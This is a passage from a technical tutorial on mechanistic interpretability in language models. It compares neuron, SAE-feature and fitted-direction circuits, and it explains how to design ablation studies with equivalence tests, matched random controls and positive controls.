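
where $M$ is the intact model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average, and $\overline{C}$ is everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 6 logits and has no preference with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 5.4 logits, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model still prefers the right verb by 0.3 logits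 without the circuit, the completeness score is 0.05.

Arora and colleagues first ranked the units with integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's effect from the average slope of the output as the unit moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. With this ranking, neurons had the hundredfold advantage over MLP output coordinates described earlier, but SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. When the researchers ranked the units with RelP instead, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the difference between neurons and SAE features of the MLP outputs disappeared.

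The 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. But the attention heads kept working normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons can do the MLP blocks' share of the task, not the whole task.

The earlier conclusion against neurons therefore depended on both the ranking method and the use of output coordinates as "neurons". According to Arora and colleagues, most previous studies ranked units with integrated gradients.

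The comparison favored features in one respect, because the researchers counted each SAE's error term, a whole vector, as a single unit. However, they used only one published set of SAEs for Llama, and a different set might have given smaller circuits. They repeated the comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with SAEs of two sizes for the smaller model. Neuron circuits were again far smaller than output-coordinate circuits and close in size to feature circuits. All this evidence comes from verb agreement in short, template-based sentences.

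### How RelP scores a neuron

RelP is short for relevance patching. Like the attribution scores described earlier, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient as if the model were much closer to linear. The model runs normally on the prompt. Then, in the backward pass, RelP treats certain quantities as constants, fixed at the values they took on that prompt:

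- the scale that each normalisation step divides by
- the attention weights, which determine how much each head reads from each position
- the multiplier inside each MLP nonlinearity

The last of these fixes a problem with ordinary gradients. Llama's MLP blocks use the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. This function reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at about $x = -1.28$. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, 0.22, and so attributes the whole output to the input, since −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

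Gated MLP blocks need one more correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. RelP halves these gradients to bring the total back to 6. Without this "half rule", the credit would double each time a path passed through an MLP block.

RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues used. But because it holds some quantities constant, it leaves out some effects. It doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a later head attends, or effects that act through the normalisation scale, like those of the entropy neurons described earlier. RelP can therefore miss important neurons, but these omissions can't inflate the measured quality of the circuits it chose, because Arora and colleagues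 tested those circuits by ablation in the original model.

RelP's advantage may also be specific to small units. When Arora and colleagues used it to find circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler gradient method that also needs no repeated steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement might be an unusually easy case for neurons, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Other researchers had traced this task in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features imitate what MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing their activations. They found groups of features for Dallas, Texas and saying the name of a capital.

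In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups as in the earlier work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

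They also tested one of the "say a capital" neurons on its own across 50 such questions. By scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of them.

This is good evidence that neurons can reveal an intermediate step without any learned features, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer. The researchers chose them by hand from a list 11 times as long, picked a multiplier for each group, and sometimes pushed neurons well outside their normal range. A fixed rule for choosing and grouping neurons would make the test more convincing, and Arora and colleagues list the need for better ways to cluster neurons as a limitation.

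### Locating a named variable

A small circuit shows which units a model needs, but not which of them carries a particular piece of information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tests whether methods can locate such information. Each task comes with a coarse causal model, as in the causal-abstraction test described earlier, and a method has to find where a language model stores one of the causal model's variables.

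In two-digit addition, for example, the variable might be the carried digit. When the model adds 17 and 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so it should carry a 1 and answer 42. When it adds 30 and 47, it has nothing to carry. If a researcher has found the units that hold the carried digit, patching their activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such patches that produce the predicted answer.

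The most accurate method overall was distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger and colleagues had developed. It starts with a few random directions at right angles to each other in a hidden vector. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $R$, and the vector is $x$ on the original prompt and $x'$ on the second, then DAS replaces $x$ with

$$x + RR^\top(x' - x)$$

This swaps in the second prompt's value along the chosen directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. DAS then trains the directions until the swap produces the answers the causal model predicts. Patching individual coordinates is a special case in which each column of $R$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

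The benchmark compares DAS with methods that choose from a fixed list of units, either the coordinates of the hidden vector or SAE features. Training these methods selects the units that best produce the answers the causal model predicts. DAS and these methods therefore all learn from the causal model, but only DAS uses it to build new directions.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average percentage over layers, followed by the result for the best layer in brackets.

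| Variable | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
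| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

In both models where Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs, plain coordinates had a higher average score than SAE features for every variable. In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored one point higher at the best layer for three variables. One of these was the carried digit, for which the researchers describe all the methods as no better than chance. Gemma 2 2B may not use a carried digit, or may store it in a form that no set of directions captures.

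*MIB* summarizes this result in its abstract by saying that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but it uses that word for any coordinate of any hidden vector. The tests used coordinates of residual-stream vectors, not MLP neurons, so the result does not show whether MLP neurons would locate these variables better than features do.

It also doesn't show that single coordinates are meaningful. The score doesn't depend on how many units a method selects, so a method can do well by finding a useful group of hundreds of coordinates that each carry a little of the variable. An SAE should need fewer units if one of its features matches the variable, but needing fewer doesn't raise its score. The score does fall when features miss part of the variable, as happens with absorption or when the information is in the error term.

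DAS beat plain coordinates in most of the comparisons, which suggests that these variables usually lie along directions that don't line up with the coordinates. This is expected in the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged basis. It's also unsurprising that a method does better when it can build its own directions.

Later work raised some scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on an open competition using the benchmark, describes two variants of DAS, both from one team, that add nonlinear steps during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, both raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%. One also raised the average for the answer's position in the colour questions from 77% to 81%. The variant the team tried on addition scored 53%, about the same as ordinary DAS.

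### One circuit for every example of a task

Arora and colleagues averaged each unit's score over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Averaging can hide differences between prompts, and it doesn't show whether the chosen units also matter for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests both points for units of different sizes. It uses five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

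For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared on this list for at least half of the prompts. They defined consistency as the share of a typical prompt's list that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed a task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

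| Unit | Ranking method | Typical share of a prompt's list in the task's circuit | Extra drop from zeroing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but barely specific. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. These behaved like neurons, whose circuits were specific but not consistent, and offered very little improvement on these measures. Zeroing a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the model's original accuracy than zeroing another task's, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Features were more consistent than neurons on five of the six tasks, but much less consistent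 than heads and blocks.

Both extremes result partly from how the study defines a circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a prompt's list contains about 23 of them. Integrated gradients filled the circuits of the two Gemma models almost entirely with MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those. A circuit that contains most of a model's MLP blocks will look the same for every prompt, and disabling it will do similar damage to every task.

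Llama 3.2 3B has 229,376 neurons, so the top 10% for each prompt is a list of about 23,000, more than 100 times the size of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit. Most of these neurons probably have tiny effects, and their order could change from one prompt to the next. At a share of 3.9%, about 900 neurons on a prompt's list would still appear on at least half of the others. Zeroing the recurring neurons usually did far more damage than zeroing random ones. The low consistency is therefore compatible with the finding that a few hundred neurons can be enough for a narrow task, but it suggests that a circuit for a whole task leaves out many neurons that score highly on individual prompts.

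The two-name task was an exception, since zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This may be because attention heads do most of the computation, as in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A null result for MLP neurons can mean that the mechanism is elsewhere in the model.

Two ranking methods, integrated gradients and RelP, gave surprisingly different circuits for the same task. Only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. For heads and blocks, the overlap was 23%, while the integrated gradients circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. Researchers should therefore not treat which neurons are in a circuit as a fact about the model, even if the circuit passes an ablation test.

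### How easy a unit is to describe

The strongest argument for features is that they are easier to understand than neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons, using the same kind of automated test as Heap and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features. In a separate test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activated a unit matched the unit's explanation, and features again scored higher.

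In a smaller, manual part of the comparison, the researchers looked through random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons. They judged the neurons much harder to interpret because they were typically polysemantic.

They also checked whether the features were just copies of neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activations. When they examined the most correlated neuron for some of these features, it almost never had a similar meaning. An SAE can therefore give researchers descriptions they could not get by examining neurons one at a time.

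This is consistent with the results on verb agreement, because Templeton and colleagues sampled neurons at random, while a circuit contains neurons selected for their effect on a task. Neurons selected this way may be easier to describe in terms of that task. One layer 17 neuron in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits is active on plural nouns in several languages. But its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the researchers recognised the pattern only by reading the examples themselves. A neuron that looks hard to interpret in an automated test may sometimes have a clear role that its description doesn't capture.

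Ease of description is also weak evidence of causal importance, as Heap and colleagues' results for models with random weights showed. A researcher who wants to browse what a model represents has good reason to use features. If she wants the smallest set of MLP units that produces verb agreement, current evidence gives her no reason to prefer features to neurons. If she wants to find where a model stores grammatical number, a direction fitted to that variable will probably work better than either.

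### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

DAS is accurate because it is free to choose which direction it fits, but that freedom can also make its results misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a fitted direction can change a model's output exactly as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the output.

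A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how. It takes a number $x$ and should return the same number. Its neurons and output are

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Neuron 1 carries $x$ but is disconnected, so the output does not depend on it. Neuron 2 is dormant. It would affect the output if it were active, but it never is. Only neuron 3 transmits $x$ to the output.

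Now suppose $x$ is 1 on the original input and 5 on the second, and a researcher patches the direction that gives equal weight to neurons 1 and 2. Moving from the first input to the second changes neuron 1 by 4 and neuron 2 by 0. The component of this change along her direction is 2 for each neuron, so the patch sets the three neurons to 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what she would expect if her direction carried $x$, even though the direction doesn't involve neuron 3. The change in neuron 1, which is disconnected from the output, determines the size of the patch, and the patch changes the output by activating neuron 2, which is otherwise dormant.

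This works for any pair of inputs, so testing the direction on new data would not reveal the problem. A DAS search scored only on the output could select this direction as easily as neuron 3. Patching neurons 1 and 2 as a group would reveal the problem, because it sets them to 5 and 0, their real values on the second input, and the output stays at 1. So a direction can have a large effect even when patching all the neurons it spans has no effect.

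Researchers can avoid the mistake in this example by using less flexible units, such as single neurons or SAE features. When they patch one neuron at a time, only neuron 3 has an effect. Because neuron 2 never varies, giving it weight in a feature for $x$ would not help an SAE trained on this layer reconstruct the activations. The misleading direction appears only when a researcher searches for any direction that produces the right output.

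MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space. Any of these could act like neuron 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported such cases in the two-name task and in factual recall. They also reported that patching a direction succeeded in the two-name task, where earlier work on the circuit had already suggested where the information should be.

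In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include several of the developers of DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field.

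The first objection has some merit. A variable spread over many neurons will often have a part that the next matrix ignores, and this alone doesn't make it the wrong variable. In the three-neuron network, the direction that weights neurons 1 and 3 equally includes neuron 1, which is disconnected. But patching this direction sets neuron 3 to 5, as the second input would, so its effect runs through the normal route. The test is whether the effect remains when the researcher removes the ignored part. With neuron 1 removed, the direction through neurons 1 and 3 still works, while the one through neurons 1 and 2 has no effect.

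The two sides therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than about how often the problem arises and what should count as an illusion. A high score on *MIB* can't settle this, because the benchmark checks whether the output changes as predicted, and intervening on the dormant direction would produce that change every time. The concern is greater for the nonlinear variants of DAS. Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that sufficiently flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about the model.

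## How to design a test that covers several levels

The researcher studying verb agreement can test neurons, groups and features on the same prompts, without deciding in advance which is the right unit. She needs to set up each test so that a null result would be informative. The steps below are in the order she would take them.

### State the claim and the smallest effect that would matter

"This layer doesn't matter for verb agreement" is too vague to test. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify the units, the prompts, the replacement values, the outcome and a margin, which is the smallest effect she would care about. She might claim that replacing the layer's neuron values on "The parents" with their values from "The parent" changes the logit difference between "are" and "is" by less than 0.2, averaged over sentences of this kind. A change of 0.2 logits changes the odds of "are"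 over "is" by a factor of about 1.2. Someone else might prefer a different margin, but she has to set hers before she sees the results, because otherwise she could pick one that they satisfy.

The outcome measure also has to detect changes of that size. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an intervention whose measured effect on free-form answers from Llama 3.2 3B was exactly zero in 1,987 of 2,010 cases, because the model always wrote its top-ranked token and the intervention rarely changed which token that was. A confidence interval from 0 to 0 here reflects a coarse measure and isn't evidence that the intervention had no effect.

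Logits can be coarse too. Yavuz ran his two-step questions in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125. He estimated the noise in his measurements by repeating 30 interventions for each question with a different batch size. The researcher should repeat a few of her own runs this way, and switch to a more precise format if the results shift by nearly as much as her margin.

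### Equivalence tests and sample sizes

An effect that is not significantly different from zero may still be large. Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts, and the change in the logit difference averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. The 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.54, so the true effect could be more than twice her margin for a negligible effect. With 10,000 prompts and the same standard deviation, an average of 0.03 would be significantly different from zero but too small to matter to her.

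An equivalence test deals with both problems. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of 0.2 or more and one to rule out an effect of −0.2 or less. If both do so at the 5% level, she can claim that the effect is within her margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

For a margin $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of prompts that gives an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero is

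$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.927 \times 1}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 214$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of failure, which splits into 10% for an estimate that is too high and 10% for one that is too low. If the true effect is 0.1, which is also within her margin, she needs about 620 prompts.

These numbers assume that the prompts are independent. If the researcher builds 214 prompts from 20 templates, they give her less information than 214 unrelated sentences would. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) accounts for related trials by resampling whole pairs of items when it estimates standard errors. It reports both whether the data meet a fixed margin and the tightest margin they support. For the researcher, the tightest margin is the size of her estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. With 214 prompts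 and an estimate of 0.03, this is 0.14, so a reader who finds 0.2 too generous can see how much stricter a margin the data would meet.

The average change can also fall within the margin when individual prompts change a lot. If an ablation raised the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 1 on the rest, the average change would be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and she would probably pass the test with 214 prompts. She should also report on how many prompts the logit difference changed by more than 0.2 in either direction.

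Adding up bounds on single neurons takes no less compute here than in the earlier example of 400 neurons. To keep the sum for a group of 100 within 0.2, each neuron needs a margin of 0.002. Even if single-neuron effects have a standard deviation of only 0.05, giving each neuron an 80% chance of passing takes about 5,400 prompts per neuron, or 540,000 ablated runs in total. An 80% chance that all 100 pass takes about 13,800 prompts per neuron if the tests are independent.

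The bound would still depend on the assumption that the effects add up. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this assumption in scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap between the total effect and the sum of the single-component effects was too large for noise to explain. The median lower bound on the gap was about 73% of the total effect. Ablating all 100 neurons together doesn't require that assumption, and takes 214 runs if the standard deviation is 1.

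### Choose the units on separate data

The researcher should choose her neurons, groups and features on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise she can mistake noise for an effect. Suppose 100 neurons have no effect, and she estimates each one's effect with a standard error of 0.01 logits. If she adds up only the positive estimates, roughly 50 of them, the total will be about 0.4 logits, twice her margin. On new prompts, the expected total for the same 50 neurons would be zero.

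SAE features need a further data split, because researchers use data both to train the SAE and to work out what each feature responds to. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia models that used 60% of the data to train SAEs, 20% to interpret the features and 20% to ablate them. Researchers should write down the members of every group, the replacement values and the margin before looking at their own test prompts.

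### Measure total and direct effects at every level

On the test prompts, she measures the total effect of each of the strongest neurons, each group, each feature and the whole layer. She then calculates each unit's direct effect from what it writes to the residual stream, and checks the result by repeating the ablation with all later blocks frozen. If she holds the normalisation scale fixed both times, the two values should agree to within rounding error. A larger disagreement points to a bug, such as an ablation at the wrong place in the block.

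The direct effect needs its own equivalence test. Suppose a group has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. The earlier table of direct and total effects lists the possible explanations. To choose between them, the researcher can repeat the removal with one later block frozen at a time and see which frozen block increases the drop to 0.5.

### Ablate growing groups and pairs

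In a layer of 14,336 neurons, like those of Llama 3.1 8B, the researcher could ablate 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 neurons, and then the whole layer. Testing these 15 group sizes on 214 prompts each takes about 3,200 runs, compared with about three million for ablating every neuron individually on the same prompts.

The shape of the curve suggests how the neurons' effects combine. A steady rise suggests many small effects that add up. A flat stretch followed by a jump suggests redundancy, or a threshold like the one in the example of 100 neurons that share a feature. If the effect rises and then falls, the neurons added later probably counteract the earlier ones. She should add neurons in order of their scores on the discovery data and also in several random orders, because single-neuron scores are highest for neurons that matter individually.

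*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the same approach for directions. It repeatedly finds a direction that carries the relevant information, deletes it and looks for another. It then compares the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions in that layer. This comparison is needed because deleting more directions might reduce performance whichever directions are chosen.

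She can look for cancellation by using the discovery data to sort the neurons into those that support "are" and those that oppose it, then ablating each set separately on the test prompts. If ablating the whole layer has no effect but ablating each set has a large effect in opposite directions, cancellation explains the layer's lack of effect.

Removing units in pairs shows which ones interact. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested every pair among 12 blocks of MambaVision, an image classifier. The model combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Nine of the 66 pairs interacted, and in each case removing both blocks reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. All nine pairs consisted of two blocks of the same type. But testing pairs can't replace testing large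 groups, as the threshold example showed.

### Use several replacement values

An ablation that has no effect with one replacement value may have an effect with another. With paired prompts such as "The parent" and "The parents", a researcher can repeat the ablation at several points on the dose axis described earlier. Ahmad and colleagues used eight doses, three of them far beyond the paired prompt's value. An effect that appears only at extreme doses is weak evidence that the model uses the unit in normal operation.

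The averages for mean ablation should come from the same kind of input as the test. In one experiment, Kousar and Zia tested MambaVision on larger images than it normally receives. When they averaged over the larger images, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points more than an arbitrary change of the same size did. The difference disappeared when they averaged over normal-sized images. For verb agreement, the researcher should average over sentences like her test sentences, not over general web text.

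Resample ablation typically changes a block's output more than mean ablation does. Kousar and Zia point out that two random outputs of a block differ by about 1.4 times as much as one output differs from the average. In their experiment, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the 12 blocks. If a researcher finds an effect only with resampling, the larger change may be the reason.

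### Compare each ablation with an arbitrary change of the same size

Removing a unit takes away whatever it computed, but it also changes the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. Mean-ablating a block adds a vector to the residual stream at each position. To separate the two effects, Kousar and Zia added the same vector at the same place but with its coordinates shuffled, so it had the same length but no longer matched anything the block had computed. They call this control a size-matched null and refer to the extra damage from the real ablation as the content effect.

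Removing one block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block. The shuffled version lowered accuracy by an average of 1.29 points over ten shuffles, so there is no evidence that the damage came from losing what the block computed. A conventional analysis would still call this block the most important.

Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The whole interval is well within the margin of 0.10 points that Kousar and Zia set after a pilot experiment and before the main runs. They based the margin partly on how much the damage varied between shuffles. The standard deviation was about 0.05 points for a typical block, so a much smaller margin would have made little sense for a single block.

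This equivalence result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons that Kousar and Zia discuss. First, effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average. In Swin-T, a classifier with only attention blocks, eight of 12 blocks had significant content effects of up to 1.25 points, but the average was 0.07. Second, a fixed margin is easier to meet when ablations have little effect on performance. Removing one block lowered performance by an average of 0.34 points in MambaVision and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to these drops, the content effects in the two models were about the same size.

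The same comparison gave a very different result for groups. Removing all six attention blocks from MambaVision caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual losses. Shuffling each block's vector separately caused a loss of only 4.2 points. But this comparison can be too lenient for groups, even when it is fair for single blocks, because the real vectors partly point the same way and add up, and separate shuffles prevent that. When Kousar and Zia applied one shuffle to all the blocks in each stage of the network, which keeps the vectors aligned, the loss rose to 7.8 points, still 12.8 points less than the loss from the real ablation. In three of the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, however, aligned shuffles explained nearly all of the extra damage.

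Shuffling can also be too harsh, because it may move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In the first layer of another attention-only classifier, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which leaves their sizes unchanged. Given the extreme residual coordinates described earlier, the researcher should use both methods.

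For groups of neurons, random groups from the same layers are a good first control, but strongly active neurons change the residual stream more than typical ones. If removing the 12 neurons being studied moves the residual stream a distance of 6, and removing 12 random neurons moves it a distance of 1, the larger movement may explain the difference in effect. Adding random vectors of length 6 would test this. Showing whether the neurons carry grammatical number would still require a content-matched control.

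Features should be compared with other features that are about as active. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers took features that were strongly associated with a particular next token and removed them one at a time. Removal clearly hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions for 45% of these features, but for only 0.5% of comparison features matched for activity and tested on the same tokens. A strong association was therefore useful evidence, though removal did not confirm it for more than half of the features.

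Matched changes also help interpret null results. If neither removing a feature nor making a random change of the same size has an effect, the model may be insensitive to any change that small at that point. If the random change clearly damages performance and removing the feature does not, there is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature.

### Check that the test can find a real effect

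A null result is weak evidence if the test would have missed a real effect. A researcher can start by checking that her code works. Huang wrote automatic checks that the ablation zeroed exactly the requested head's part of the vector, and that removing the ablation restored the original output. *What Would Falsify It?* describes making one large edit to confirm that the intervention could change the output.

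These checks do not show that the test can detect an effect as small as her margin. For that she needs a positive control, a case where she knows roughly how large the effect is. One way to create one is to add a small component that favours "are" over "is" to a neuron's write vector, and increase it until the model's final logit difference rises by 0.2. If the neuron's activation is 2.5 and the normalisation scale is 3, the component needs a dot product of about 0.24 with the difference between the two unembedding vectors, ignoring any response from later layers. She then runs the whole procedure on the altered model. Ablating the neuron should now lower the logit difference by 0.2 more than it did before.

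She can also plant effects at other levels. By spreading the 0.2 over 100 neurons, she can test whether her groups of increasing size would reveal an effect that no single-neuron test can find. To test the feature ablation, she can plant an effect along an SAE feature's direction.

The alternative is to reuse an effect that others have established. Kousar and Zia froze parts of the mechanism that lets Mamba blocks adapt to their input, to measure how much MambaVision depends on it. To check their code, they ran it on a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences, a task that needs the mechanism. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. Freezing either of two parts of the mechanism cut this difference to less than 0.5 nats. The method can therefore detect a very large effect, but a planted effect would better test its sensitivity near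 the margin.

The Pythia researchers used positive controls for the same reason. When an ablation fails to confirm a feature's apparent meaning, the description may be wrong, or the test may be too insensitive.

### A null result in a model of single cells

A null result can be hard to interpret even when it holds under several kinds of intervention, as in Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Some researchers read Geneformer's attention patterns as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their patterns matched a database of known regulatory pairs. The outcome measure was how well attention scores predicted which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

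The intact model scored 0.704. Zeroing the five highest-ranked heads or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 left the score unchanged, and zeroing the top 50 heads lowered it only to 0.701. The score also hardly changed when Kendiukhov made the top heads attend equally to every gene. All these interventions visibly changed the model's internal activations.

The null result for the attention heads is precise. The reported effect size for the top 50 implies that the true drop is unlikely to exceed about 0.005, or roughly 2% of the score above chance. Statistical significance is the wrong criterion here, because another change, making attention uniform in the top five heads, produced a significant drop (p = 0.004) of only 0.0004, which is far too small to matter.

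The MLP result may be uninformative. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for the attention patterns in layer 13. If the ablation experiments took the outcome from that layer, the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 could not affect it, because they come after the attention in layer 13. The same would apply to the heads in layer 14, and removing all of those also changed the score by 0.0000. Zeroing the MLP block in layer 8, which comes earlier, lowered the score by 0.005. Checking that an intervention changed the model's activations doesn't rule out this problem, because activations can change in places that can't affect the outcome.

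Zeroing 20 random heads lowered the score by 0.007, more than zeroing the top 50 did, and Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The difference could also be due to which layers the heads were in. The match with known regulation was strongest in late layers, so more of the top heads may come after the point where the outcome was fixed. Random heads from the same layers as the top heads would have been a fairer comparison. More random sets would also have helped, since zeroing 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002.

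The study gives good evidence against the claim that, in the one cell type used for the ablations, this measure depends on the 50 heads whose attention best matches known regulation. It doesn't rule out regulatory information in other heads, in the MLP blocks or in directions of the residual stream. Because the experiments measured total effects, it also doesn't rule out that some heads contribute in the intact model but other components take over when those heads are removed.

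Kendiukhov interprets the null results as a sign that the signal is spread redundantly across the network. But showing redundancy requires finding a larger group whose removal lowers the score. The network may instead have contained little regulatory signal to remove. Variation in a gene's activity between cells was a much better predictor than attention, with a score of 0.881, and adding attention scores to such simple measurements did not improve predictions. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no decisive positive control shows that the method could recover a known regulatory mechanism.

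### Correct for the number of tests

Testing many units produces false positives, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests. The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. Ahmad et al. and Kendiukhov instead limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. That is reasonable for listing candidates, but Holm is safer for claims about a particular neuron.

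Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of prompts she needs. If the standard deviation is 1, she needs about 196 prompts to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power in a single test. If she runs 100 tests, she needs about 467 prompts for each, according to a formula that Kendiukhov gives, and more if the data contain extreme values.

The number of tests also affects how many random directions a researcher needs. *Refit the Probe* compares each ablation with 500 random directions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. That was enough for its eight main tests, because multiplying 0.002 by 8 to correct for multiple comparisons gives 0.016, which is still below 0.05. With 100 tests, the smallest corrected p-value would be about 0.2, so no effect could be significant, however large. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take at least 1,999 random directions.

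Correction makes effects harder to detect, so a result that loses significance after correction is not evidence that the effect is negligible. For equivalence tests, the need for correction depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that every unit on her list is within its margin, each unit must pass at the 5% level, and no further correction is needed because the claim fails if any unit fails. If she tests many units and reports only the ones that pass, she needs correction because some will pass by luck.

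### From results to conclusions

In the table, "negligible" means that a unit passed an equivalence test, not that its effect was non-significant.

| Pattern of results | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| An effect is not significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin | Nothing yet. She needs more prompts or a less noisy outcome measure. |
| Every single neuron is negligible, and she has not tested the group | The model can do without any one of these neurons. The group may still matter. |
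| Every single neuron is negligible, but the group has a larger effect than matched changes | The group matters, although no member is indispensable. Growing groups can help to tell small additive effects from redundancy. |
| The group is negligible, but its supporting and opposing members have clear effects when she removes them separately | The members' effects cancel. |
| The group's total effect is negligible, but its direct effect is not | The group contributes to the answer's score, but later layers compensate for its loss or already cancel its write. |
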